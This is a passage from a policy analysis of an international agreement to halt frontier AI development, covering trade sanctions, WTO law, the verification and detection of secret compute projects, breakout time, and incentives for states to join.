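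American behaviour since then has made promises of relief harder to believe. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 war, but the sanctions stayed in place and the United States invaded in 2003. NATO helped to overthrow Gaddafi eight years after the Libyan deal. In 2018 the Trump administration left the agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, although evidence showed that Iran was complying. A roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for international security scholars, links this to party politics, because American presidents are tempted to break commitments made by predecessors from the other party. CNAS suggests involving Congress in such deals early, providing relief promptly, and settling the nuclear question without waiting to resolve every other dispute. All three measures would also help an AI agreement.

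### The Montreal Protocol

Supporters of trade penalties in treaties often cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Parties had to stop importing the main ones, CFCs and halons, from non-parties in 1990. In 1993 they had to stop exporting these chemicals to non-parties, and they also stopped importing refrigerators, air conditioners and some other products that contained them. A non-party that kept to the treaty's limits could apply for an exemption.

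Each country that joined left the remaining outsiders with fewer places to buy and sell, so staying out became steadily less attractive. In a race to AGI, each country that signs also leaves the holdouts with one fewer competitor, which makes staying out more tempting. A similar rule could offset some of that growing temptation.

Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, but it isn't clear how much its trade ban had to do with this. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, joined in 1992, and accounts of the treaty usually give the ban some of the credit. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. By then, chemical companies also had substitutes to sell. Barrett's review of environmental treaties gives some indirect support for trade measures. According to Nordhaus, Barrett found very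 few treaties that made countries do much more for a global public good than they would have done anyway, and the successful ones included penalties unrelated to the treaty's subject.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus's model divides the world into 15 regions, each of which decides whether to join a club. Members must charge at least a set price for carbon emissions, and they put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. Each region weighs the cost of cutting emissions, the climate damage it avoids, and the tariffs' effect on its income. Nordhaus looks for a stable club, one that no region or group of regions would gain by joining or leaving. He tested 44 combinations of carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton) and tariffs (from 0% to 10%).

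In Nordhaus's model, no region joined the climate coalition without a tariff, whatever the carbon price. When the model started with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and no penalties, the coalition dissolved completely. Small tariffs had a large effect. At $25 a ton, a 1% tariff left six regions outside, and a tariff of 2% or more brought in essentially all of them. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of what full cooperation would. At $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions out.

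For example, if the other rich countries have joined at $25 a ton, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off without tariffs, but $44.1 billion a year better off with a 4% tariff on outsiders. Most of that change comes from $36.7 billion a year in tariff revenue, which would disappear once everyone had joined. But staying out would also cost the United States $15.6 billion a year in lost trade income, and avoiding that loss would be enough by itself to make joining worthwhile.

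The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the harm from the tariff stays the same. Most regions would then rather pay the tariff than join. With so few members, the club's tariffs affect little of the outsiders' trade, which gives outsiders little reason to join.

For a state that wants to race, a halt to AI is much more like the $100 club than the $25 one. The $15.6 billion penalty was about 0.1% of American output in 2011, the year the model uses. In RAND's scenario, AI agents would add 3.8 percentage points to annual economic growth, a gain 38 times the size of the penalty in the first year alone. A coalition could set tariffs far above 4%, but the gap is so wide that tariffs look like a way to bring in free riders rather than states that want to race.

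Nordhaus also leaves out a feature that an AI agreement would certainly have, a threshold beyond which damage becomes unlimited. His model assumes that each extra ton of carbon does about the same damage. With such a threshold, he expects that several different groups of countries could each keep the world below it, and the club might be unstable as members tried to leave that job to one another. A dangerous level of AI is that sort of threshold, except that a single capable state can cross it alone, so the agreement would need every capable state to comply.

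The low tariffs in the model also depend on the assumption that outsiders don't retaliate. In *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, Hagen and Schneider find that if outsiders do retaliate, tariffs help only a club that is already large, and may otherwise reduce cooperation. They conclude that such a club needs both Europe and the United States. According to a footnote in Hagen's *Trade Sanctions and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, Böhringer and colleagues found in 2016 that trade measures could help even under the threat of retaliation, though they didn't test whether members would want to stay. This suggests that the United States, China and Europe should all join an AI agreement before its members impose tariffs on outsiders.

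Iverson (2024) proposes a two-tier climate club to increase what a small group of countries can achieve. Countries in the lower tier must charge a fixed fraction of the upper tier's average carbon price or face tariffs. In the model, the United States and the European Union form a stable upper tier, and global emission cuts reach a third of the efficient level. Cuts of that size would be valuable for the climate, but a similarly partial result may be worthless for AI if one lower-tier state can still build superintelligence. A lower tier could still suit duties such as reporting chip sales, which a reluctant government might accept to keep its access to foreign markets.

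### Import bans on AI services

The MIRI team proposes that parties ban imports of AI services developed in non-party countries, mainly for commercial reasons. A company outside the agreement wouldn't have to pay for monitoring or safety rules, so it could undercut companies inside, which would then lobby their own governments to stay out. The ban would also take away much of what a free rider hoped to earn.

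A ban on importing AI models from holdouts would be harder to enforce than the Montreal Protocol's ban on importing refrigerators containing CFCs. A customer inside the coalition could download a holdout's open-weight model and run it locally, so parties would have to police possession as well as imports. They also couldn't easily detect software, drug designs or advice produced with a banned model. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced the same problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing them, and decided that a ban wasn't feasible. A uniform tariff on imports from holdouts, like the one Nordhaus proposed, avoids this problem because customs officers need to know only which country the goods came from.

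The ban may also become harder to maintain over time. At first, coalition customers would lose little, since their own models would be about as good as the holdout's. But if the holdout kept improving its models while the coalition's stayed the same, its services would become more tempting, especially in medicine. The coalition would then be asking its citizens to go without treatments available in the holdout country. An import ban is therefore likely to be most useful early, against a holdout whose models are no better than the coalition's.

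### The legal ground

Coalition members can withhold trade, aid or visas without legal justification if no treaty obliges them to provide these. Lawyers call such measures retorsion.

A countermeasure is a normally illegal act, such as suspending a trade agreement, that a state takes in response to another state's breach of international law. Under the accepted conditions, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a countermeasure must be proportionate, should be reversible as far as possible, and cannot involve force. A coalition could take countermeasures against a party that cheated on the AI agreement, but it would have difficulty justifying them against a holdout that never signed, because the holdout hasn't broken the agreement. The coalition might argue that building superintelligence violates the customary duty not to let one's territory be a source of serious harm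 to other countries, but no court has applied that duty to AI.

World trade law is the larger obstacle, because most possible holdouts belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its members have promised to treat one another equally and, with some exceptions, not to ban imports. Nordhaus accepts that a penalty tariff would conflict with these promises and proposes changing the rules to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. But a change to the equal-treatment rule takes effect only when every WTO member accepts it, including the holdout.

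The coalition would probably have to rely on the security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, or on its counterpart for services. These let a member take action that it "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations, including war or an "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each country decides for itself when the exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed, and found that one did between Russia and Ukraine. In 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium qualified for the exception.

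A coalition that had halted its own AI projects at great expense would have a better case at the WTO than the United States had for its steel tariffs, because the halt would show that it believed there was an emergency. Even if it lost, it could keep its penalties for years. Trade disputes usually take more than a year, the losing side normally owes nothing for past harm, and the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. Legality matters more for keeping other countries' support, because a government that thinks the penalties are illegal has a good excuse to keep trading with the holdout.

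### Slow sanctions and a fast race

The hardest problem with applying sanctions to AI is that they work slowly. In Hufbauer's data, successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.5 years, while the leading countries in AI are only months apart. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 125-fold in 4.4 years, so a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^24, though an isolated holdout would improve more slowly. Sanctions that begin when a large project is already running will probably come too late, as they did with most nuclear programmes.

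Trade penalties can damage economies quickly without bringing compliance. The Global Stability Network, a group that studies economic alternatives to military deterrence, cites the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Oil prices quadrupled within a year and Western economies went into recession, but the embargo did not achieve its original aims.

A state that expects to win a decisive strategic advantage may also expect to escape sanctions. The ambitious state in the earlier example would keep suffering from sanctions only if it lost the race and no catastrophe occurred, and it puts the chance of that at 16%. Sanctions therefore have to exert nearly all of their pressure before the race ends.

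Denying a holdout chips can prolong the AI race, which gives sanctions time to work. The two measures are much more effective together, because either one alone leaves the holdout time or money to work around it.

The coalition can also make its threats early, before a government has spent billions and staked its reputation on a project. This follows directly from Miller's results. The Global Stability Network likewise wants governments to spell out the consequences publicly in advance, so that leaders and citizens in the target country know what to expect. A state that hasn't yet built its data centres would only have to forgo building them, and it could comply without looking as if it had surrendered.

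Investors may react faster than governments. Building frontier AI takes enormous amounts of outside capital, and a lender or pension fund can pull out as soon as it learns that a project will lose access to dollars and to customers in the coalition. The MIRI team expects companies in non-party countries to lobby against joining, because they would keep the profits of success without bearing the losses from a disaster. Secondary sanctions on these companies' banks, suppliers and shareholders would give some of them a reason to lobby for joining. Such pressure would do little against a project that a government funds from its own budget and staffs with its own citizens.

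Once a holdout goes ahead, Hufbauer advises imposing sanctions at full strength from the start. When the goal was major, successful sanctions cost the target nearly ten times as much as failed ones. Slow escalation also gives a government time to adapt and rally its people. Coalitions find it difficult to start at full strength because they spend months negotiating and often settle for weaker measures that every member can accept, as the Western allies did over Crimea in 2014.

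A treaty could settle beforehand when sanctions apply by listing the acts that trigger them, such as a training run above 10^24 FLOP, and making the sanctions automatic unless members vote to stop them. Under a similar mechanism in the 2015 Iran deal, any of the main parties could report a serious violation, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, so no veto could protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. A month is fast enough to matter even in an AI race, but the 30 days would start only when somebody could show that the forbidden training run took place.

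## Verification and the detection of secret AI projects

Verification is the means by which states check whether others keep to an agreement. It lets a hesitant state confirm that rivals who signed have stopped, and it lets the coalition detect that a holdout is approaching a dangerous system while there is still time to act.

Verifying compliance and detecting secret projects require different tools because parties to an agreement consent to checks and non-parties don't. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes cooperative methods from unilateral ones. A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but from orbit a forbidden training run looks much like a busy chatbot service, whereas an inspector inside can ask what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues therefore think unilateral methods are of limited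 use for learning what another state computes.

### Checking the parties

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would start by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because only a few factories make the chips and several modest sites could train one model together. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that a register following every new chip from the factory to a monitored site would leave only the older chips to find.

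Chips could also report their own location. A server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within a millisecond means the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could answer from a different machine. Today's chips probably don't protect their keys well enough against a determined government.

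It is harder to check what the chips are doing. In compute accounting, each site keeps a register of its jobs, inspectors test the register, and the site shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. The unexplained share must be small, because ten thousand H100s at half speed perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations a month, and 8% of that is enough to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft. A site of that size that left 1% of its work unexplained could reach the limit in eight months.

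Inspectors could test the register by rerunning a random sample of jobs. If they reran 1%, a site with 300 false entries would have about a 95% chance of getting caught. Both governments would have to trust the computers used for the reruns not to leak anything, which Scher and Thiergart consider very hard to achieve.

A cruder method is to restrict the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, whereas chips that answer users' questions mostly send text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast links within each group and very slow links between groups. At 10 megabytes a second, a full update for a model with a trillion parameters would take more than a day to send, even at one byte per parameter. Researchers are working on training methods that communicate less, so this barrier may weaken. *Can governments quickly and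 cheaply slow AI training?* proposes other measures, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes so that nobody can copy out a partly trained model. Its rough guess is that governments would need about a year to install these measures and developers at least another year to get around them, unless AI speeds up the developers' work.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would build verification into the hardware by placing a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, or control which other chips that chip can connect to. A protective enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. If the device can also switch chips off, whoever controls it has leverage over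 the chips' owner, so Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that several parties should have to approve any shutdown.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify large-scale AI work. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence need relatively little preparation. Security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters still need substantial research, and until that research is done a state could probably get around them. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but governments could after five years of serious effort.

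That forecast is encouraging because Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions: training across many small sites works almost as well as training in one place, algorithms improve quickly, armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and the treaty covers that work too. But the forecast is about equipment that mostly doesn't exist and that no hostile government has yet tried to defeat.

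A halt is easier to verify than a set of rules about permitted training. Inspectors don't need to know anything about AI to confirm that a chip has no power, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat switching off a whole site as the fallback whenever other checks are inconclusive. MIRI's draft could therefore take effect before most of the advanced verification tools are ready, if governments accepted the cost of idle chips.

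### What outsiders can see

Inspections of declared sites do not show whether a state has undeclared ones. Iraq passed inspections of its declared nuclear sites in the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 war. A holdout state has not joined the agreement, so it need not declare any sites.

Satellites can photograph any country without permission, while aircraft need access to its airspace. The clearest sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the time each site would need for a training run, assuming the chips run at half speed.

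| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 130 MW | Very large cooling plant and power supply | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | 2.3 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 23 days | 6 years |
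| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 8 months | 63 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW. They admit that this rests on a single study, whose software found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do much better. Small data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records, because they use no more power than many ordinary businesses. Even a large one can resemble a cryptocurrency mine, and outsiders usually need the utility's cooperation to see the records.

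A site that looks like any other building could therefore break MIRI's 10^24 FLOP ban in eight months. The resulting model wouldn't be especially dangerous, since developers had already trained dozens of models on that scale by mid-2025. Satellites are much better at revealing a holdout that builds a frontier data centre than at enforcing the draft's exact limits. But a holdout could also split its chips between sites. Scher and Thiergart think that sites with about 5,000 chips each, half the size that satellites reliably find, could carry out a large run together.

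Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Satellites are often most useful during construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of sites in Ajman and Memphis with the companies' announcements and finds that they don't always match.

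Building a data centre under the sea is an unattractive way to hide it. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, find that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would not. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 interruptions in 54 days, and fixing many common faults requires a person to unplug or clean a part. Satellites would probably miss the heat from a running site, but the specialised shipyards and cable-laying ships needed to build it would be conspicuous. Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as ordinary industry.

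### Purchase records, spies and whistleblowers

Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough ceiling on the size of any hidden cluster, but ownership alone doesn't show where a chip is.

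Records miss many smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, less than half the median. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together they were worth $13.4 million, the price of only about 430 H100s in 2025.

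Intelligence agencies can sometimes find chips that records fail to trace. According to Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026), a US official said that the Chinese company DeepSeek was believed to have a data centre full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, though the United States was unsure how DeepSeek had obtained them. If the official was right, American intelligence found this large stock of restricted chips only after DeepSeek had trained a model on them.

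A project also has to keep its staff quiet. If each employee independently has a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year, a project with 500 employees has a 92% chance of exposure each year, while one with 50 has a 22% chance. Real employees don't act independently, and a state that vets them and can punish their families can make exposure much less likely. The coalition can offer informants money and asylum even if the holdout has signed nothing.

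*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but flood agencies with false information, so they will need human sources more. It also warns that the other side could use AI to predict where spies will operate.

### How much could China hide after signing?

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. A passage quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. This 80% confidence interval assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both sides act competently. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone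 finds them later.

That is a small share of a very large total, but it is enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about a day and a half if the chips could work together at half speed. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the group calculated such a project would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The calculation therefore assumes that a decisive system needs vastly more compute than today's models, or that the hidden project can't easily get better algorithms. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that it is still very uncertain.

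The group's plan for monitoring declared sites looks inexpensive. In their summary of the scenario, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and say monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Alexander says the technology would take one or two years to get ready, while Harack and colleagues say five.

Verification doesn't have to catch every cheat to deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies the principle from cryptography that a party that needs to stay hidden won't cheat if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the gain from cheating. If the chance is 50%, the loss has to be more than twice the gain. As with sanctions, this works only if the state is punished before it has won the race.

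### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state needs to reach the forbidden capability after openly breaking the limits. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it usually means the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The 2015 Iran deal aimed to extend Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. Breakout time is harder to estimate for AI because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system takes, whereas physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb takes.

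A secret project starts the clock before anyone sees it. The coalition can respond in time only if

detection delay + decision delay < build time + C / (N × s)

Here C is the compute needed for a dangerous system, N is the number of chips and s is the speed of each chip. The coalition also needs enough time for its response to work before the project finishes.

According to Epoch AI figures cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the fastest frontier data centre so far was built in about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt site allows twelve. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10^27 FLOP to train, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the holdout has 100,000 H100s but no data centre to put them in. Construction takes four months and training nearly eight, so the holdout needs almost a year. If the coalition spots the construction by satellite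 after two months and takes three more to decide, it has over six months left to act.

A secret project is much harder to catch in time if the data centre already exists, because the holdout needs only the eight months for training and there is no construction to see. Outsiders might not know that the run had started until an insider told them or the model appeared. With a million chips instead of 100,000, the run takes 23 days, less than the 30-day wait in the Iran deal's sanctions mechanism.

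Better algorithms shorten training by reducing C. At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the eight-month run would take about two and a half months a year later, and 26 days a year after that. A holdout that starts from a stolen or published model could skip much of the training.

The coalition could gain time by setting an earlier threshold for accusing a state, for example the purchase of 10,000 chips or the start of construction. It would then accuse more innocent projects, because a data centre for ordinary business looks much the same as one for a secret AI project. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of them would produce between 17 and 66 false alarms, each of which could start a crisis.

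Ambiguous evidence also slows decisions. Governments remember the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, and will want proof before they give up trade or risk a war. An intelligence agency may withhold that proof to avoid exposing its source. Coalition members can decide faster if they agree beforehand on what evidence is enough.

A holdout will consider all this before deciding whether to join. The ambitious state in the earlier example would join only if it thought others had more than a 65% chance of stopping its project. If the coalition has an 80% chance of detecting the project in time, and an 80% chance of stopping it once detected, the combined chance is 64%, just below the state's threshold for joining.

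### Inspection and secrets

Governments may refuse inspections because data centres hold things worth stealing, including models, the methods used to train them, users' conversations and sometimes military work. Harack and colleagues treat the conflict between openness and security as the central political difficulty for some agreements. Exempting military sites would make an agreement easier to sign but would leave an obvious place to cheat.

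*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to check a site without reading everything in it. Devices on the cables would compute a short code, or hash, for all the data entering and leaving, and the operator would keep the data. An auditor could later pick some of the codes and require the operator to send the corresponding data to a secure facility, which would check whether it complied with the rules. If the operator had altered the data, the codes would no longer match. The design also includes a gateway to block hidden signals that the codes wouldn't capture.

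A slow connection out of the checking facility would protect large secrets better than small ones. It could keep a model's weights from leaving, because they take up a lot of data. But a valuable training method could be described in a few pages, which might get through almost any connection. Under a halt, a rival would have less use for such a method because it couldn't legally train with it, but the danger would return if the agreement collapsed.

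Declaring a data centre also reveals its location to rivals who might attack it. This adds more risk for smaller or military sites than for the largest ones, which satellites can already find. Parties could limit that risk by moving AI chips into a few large data centres away from other sensitive facilities.

### Algorithmic progress and the limits of detection

Better algorithms and chips could eventually leave inspectors with very little to find. If a dangerous capability takes 10,000 chips today and the requirement falls threefold each year, it will take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. According to the table above, satellites usually find a site with 10,000 chips, but 120 fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of verification.

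Tracking chips is the best reply to this objection, because a register works equally well for sites of any size. If every new chip goes to a monitored data centre, the hidden stock can only shrink as old chips fail. But this works only if the register is nearly complete and the coalition controls production. It would help little against a holdout that makes its own chips, or if ordinary gaming processors became powerful enough to matter.

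Alexander accepts that once someone can train a dangerous AI on the hardware of a university lab, agreements between states that don't trust each other will stop working. The AI Futures Project sees this as a reason to solve the safety problem within a decade or two. MIRI's draft relies instead on research restrictions to slow progress toward that point. Inspectors would have to check compliance largely by interviewing researchers and watching where they work, and they could do neither in a holdout state without its consent.

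## Rewards for joining and terms of exit

A government that signs an agreement lets inspectors in, so the coalition no longer has to rely on satellites and spies to monitor it. To persuade a government to sign, the coalition has to make membership worth more to it than racing. For the ambitious state in the earlier example, that means nearly doubling the agreement's value, though many governments would need much less.

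The rewards the coalition can offer depend on whether anyone is still building AGI. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) describe three things that leading states could share: inputs such as chips and data, access to finished AI systems, and the money those systems earn. But under a halt like MIRI's, there might be no AGI revenue to share for decades. The coalition would then have to offer existing AI, or things that have little to do with AI.

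### What each reward would buy

The MIRI Technical Governance Team regards access to the coalition's computing clusters as the natural reward, with members using them under supervision for work such as drug discovery. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) goes further and proposes an agreement under which a country could import advanced chips only if its AI rules met an international agency's standards. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item on the nuclear exporters' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A state that refused the terms would therefore struggle to find another seller.

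Supervised chips should appeal to a free rider that wants data centres for the business they bring. They would have little appeal for a state that hopes to win the AI race, because supervision is meant to prevent the training run it wants the chips for.

Access to current AI models is a weaker reward because most countries already have it. Dennis and colleagues note that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were on sale almost everywhere by January 2025, and anyone can download an open-weight model. The coalition could offer better access than the public gets. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) suggests giving partner states monitored access to private models one to three generations behind the best, or to narrow models for fields such as healthcare. The provider could slow or cut off this access, which makes the offer safer for the provider but less attractive to partner states. Dennis and colleagues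 warn that a country that had planned around such benefits could be worse off than before if the provider withdrew them.

Poorer countries may care more about the costs of membership. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects small states to hesitate because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies and they have few intelligence services to build on. It wants richer members to share the cost and provide technical help. This support would be cheap. Most of these states were never going to build AGI themselves, but a foreign lab could move to one that stayed outside the agreement. The sums offered so far are small. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million for AI access and training in developing countries, which would have bought about 3,200 H100s at 2025 prices.

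A security guarantee is meant to attract states that race out of fear, while a seat in decisions is meant to attract middle powers that resent taking orders. MIRI's draft gives middle powers little say. The Executive Council can admit new members, but other parties may only recommend amendments, and an amendment binds everyone once the Council agrees to it. A middle power would therefore be accepting rules that Washington and Beijing could later rewrite without it. Adding seats to the Council would help, but each new veto would make it slower to act.

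Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Sharing benefits, such as money or medical AI models, leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, while sharing power, such as a veto over how a leading model is used, changes it. A state asked to give up its own advanced AI programme may demand power, because benefits alone would leave it with little if the other side broke the deal. Justen also warns that states may speed up their programmes to be rewarded for stopping them. A coalition could avoid this by basing rewards on population or need, but it would then offer too little to the states with the most to give up.

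### The nuclear bargain

President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, the American programme of civilian nuclear aid, in 1953. The NPT later included a similar exchange, and its Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear technology. People who propose benefit-sharing for AI often have this bargain in mind.

There is little evidence that nuclear technology itself drew states into the NPT. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied how civilian nuclear aid affected the countries that received it. In related work, Fuhrmann used more than 2,000 bilateral agreements from 1950 to 2000 to examine which countries received aid. Suppliers mostly helped their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, other democracies. Concern about the spread of weapons explained very little. A country with the right political ties could therefore get help without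 joining the NPT. In 2008, at American urging, the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their ban on sales to countries without full inspections, though India had never signed the NPT and had tested nuclear weapons. An AI coalition that sold chips to friendly holdouts would similarly give states less reason to join.

The more serious charge is that civilian nuclear aid helped some countries toward a bomb. *Spreading Temptation* finds that even harmless-looking help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, made states more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, report a similar link for fuel-cycle aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects NPT members. A guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations cites Iran, which between 1988 and 1992 secretly practised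 extracting plutonium from fuel irradiated in its Tehran research reactor. The United States had supplied that reactor in the 1960s.

More reassuringly, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that states with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons, or to acquire them if they tried. A power programme adds technical skill, but its foreign suppliers, visible sites and inspectors make a secret weapons project easier to detect, and it gives the state more to lose from sanctions. Hymans (2011) even argues that civilian nuclear cooperation can hold back a developing country's capacity to build weapons.

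These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements of every kind, while Miller looked at countries building or running power reactors. Few states have ever sought a bomb, so a handful of cases could change either result. Together, the studies support offering help that comes with inspectors and keeps the recipient dependent on the supplier, and they are evidence against simply handing over equipment and skills.

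That matters even more for AI, because a data centre that serves hospitals could switch to a forbidden training run the same day, whereas a state with a power reactor still needs a separate plant to extract plutonium for a bomb. Letting members use chips at a monitored site abroad is therefore much safer than shipping the chips to them, and the coalition can end the arrangement without having to recover any chips.

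### Alliance guarantees

Protection has a better record than technology as a reward for joining. West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, in the agreements that brought it into NATO. American forces and nuclear weapons stationed there gave it much of the security that its own bomb would have provided. American threats in 1975 stopped South Korea from buying a plutonium plant, but some weapons research continued while President Carter planned to withdraw American ground troops. The research ended in the early 1980s, after President Reagan promised that the troops would stay.

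Ukraine got a much weaker promise. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its soil in return for money, reactor fuel and assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine had never had full control of the warheads, so keeping them might not have protected it, but a government that is offered written assurances today will remember the case and ask for troops, or for a treaty that commits an ally to fight.

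A security guarantee should work better under a halt than during a race. If nobody has ASI, existing armies and nuclear weapons are enough to back it. During a race, the protected state can't be sure its ally could still defend it against a rival that built ASI first. But guarantees can't work for the strongest states, since nobody can protect the United States or China from the other.

### The state that is ahead

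The leader gives up more under equal terms. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. In Aarne and Petrie's example, the leader would sign only if the agreement were worth about 8% more to it.

The laggard could compensate the leader with benefits unrelated to AI, such as access to its markets or a stable supply of minerals. The leader can see whether it receives these, so the promise is easier to trust than most. The agreement could also compensate the leader by letting it keep more chips.

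Proportional limits preserve the leading state's advantage. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. An equal cap at China's level would require the United States to give up 86% of its compute and China none. If both countries instead gave up half, the ratio would stay the same. This might satisfy Washington, but if the agreement broke down, a training run that took the United States one month would take China about seven. China is unlikely to accept second place permanently, and other states in its position would probably object too.

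The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty shows how a deal that fixes countries' relative strength can break down. It allowed the United States, Britain and Japan battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3, which roughly reflected their strength when they signed. Many Japanese naval officers saw the ratio as a humiliation. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. They had still prevented a great deal of shipbuilding for fourteen years, which is a very long time in AI development. A ratio that moved slowly toward equality might have lasted longer, but the United States and Britain would have had to agree to give up their lead on a schedule.

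A shared project would avoid fixed ratios by having rivals build advanced AI together. Belfield proposes that the United States start one with its allies and seek agreements with adversaries later. China would probably see the early years of that plan as a larger American project. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting the halt. Finke sees two problems with this condition. Governments may never agree to create the project, because it could become more powerful than any single member. And if a particular state has to take part, that state can keep the limits in force by refusing.

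### Why promises of future gains are hard to believe

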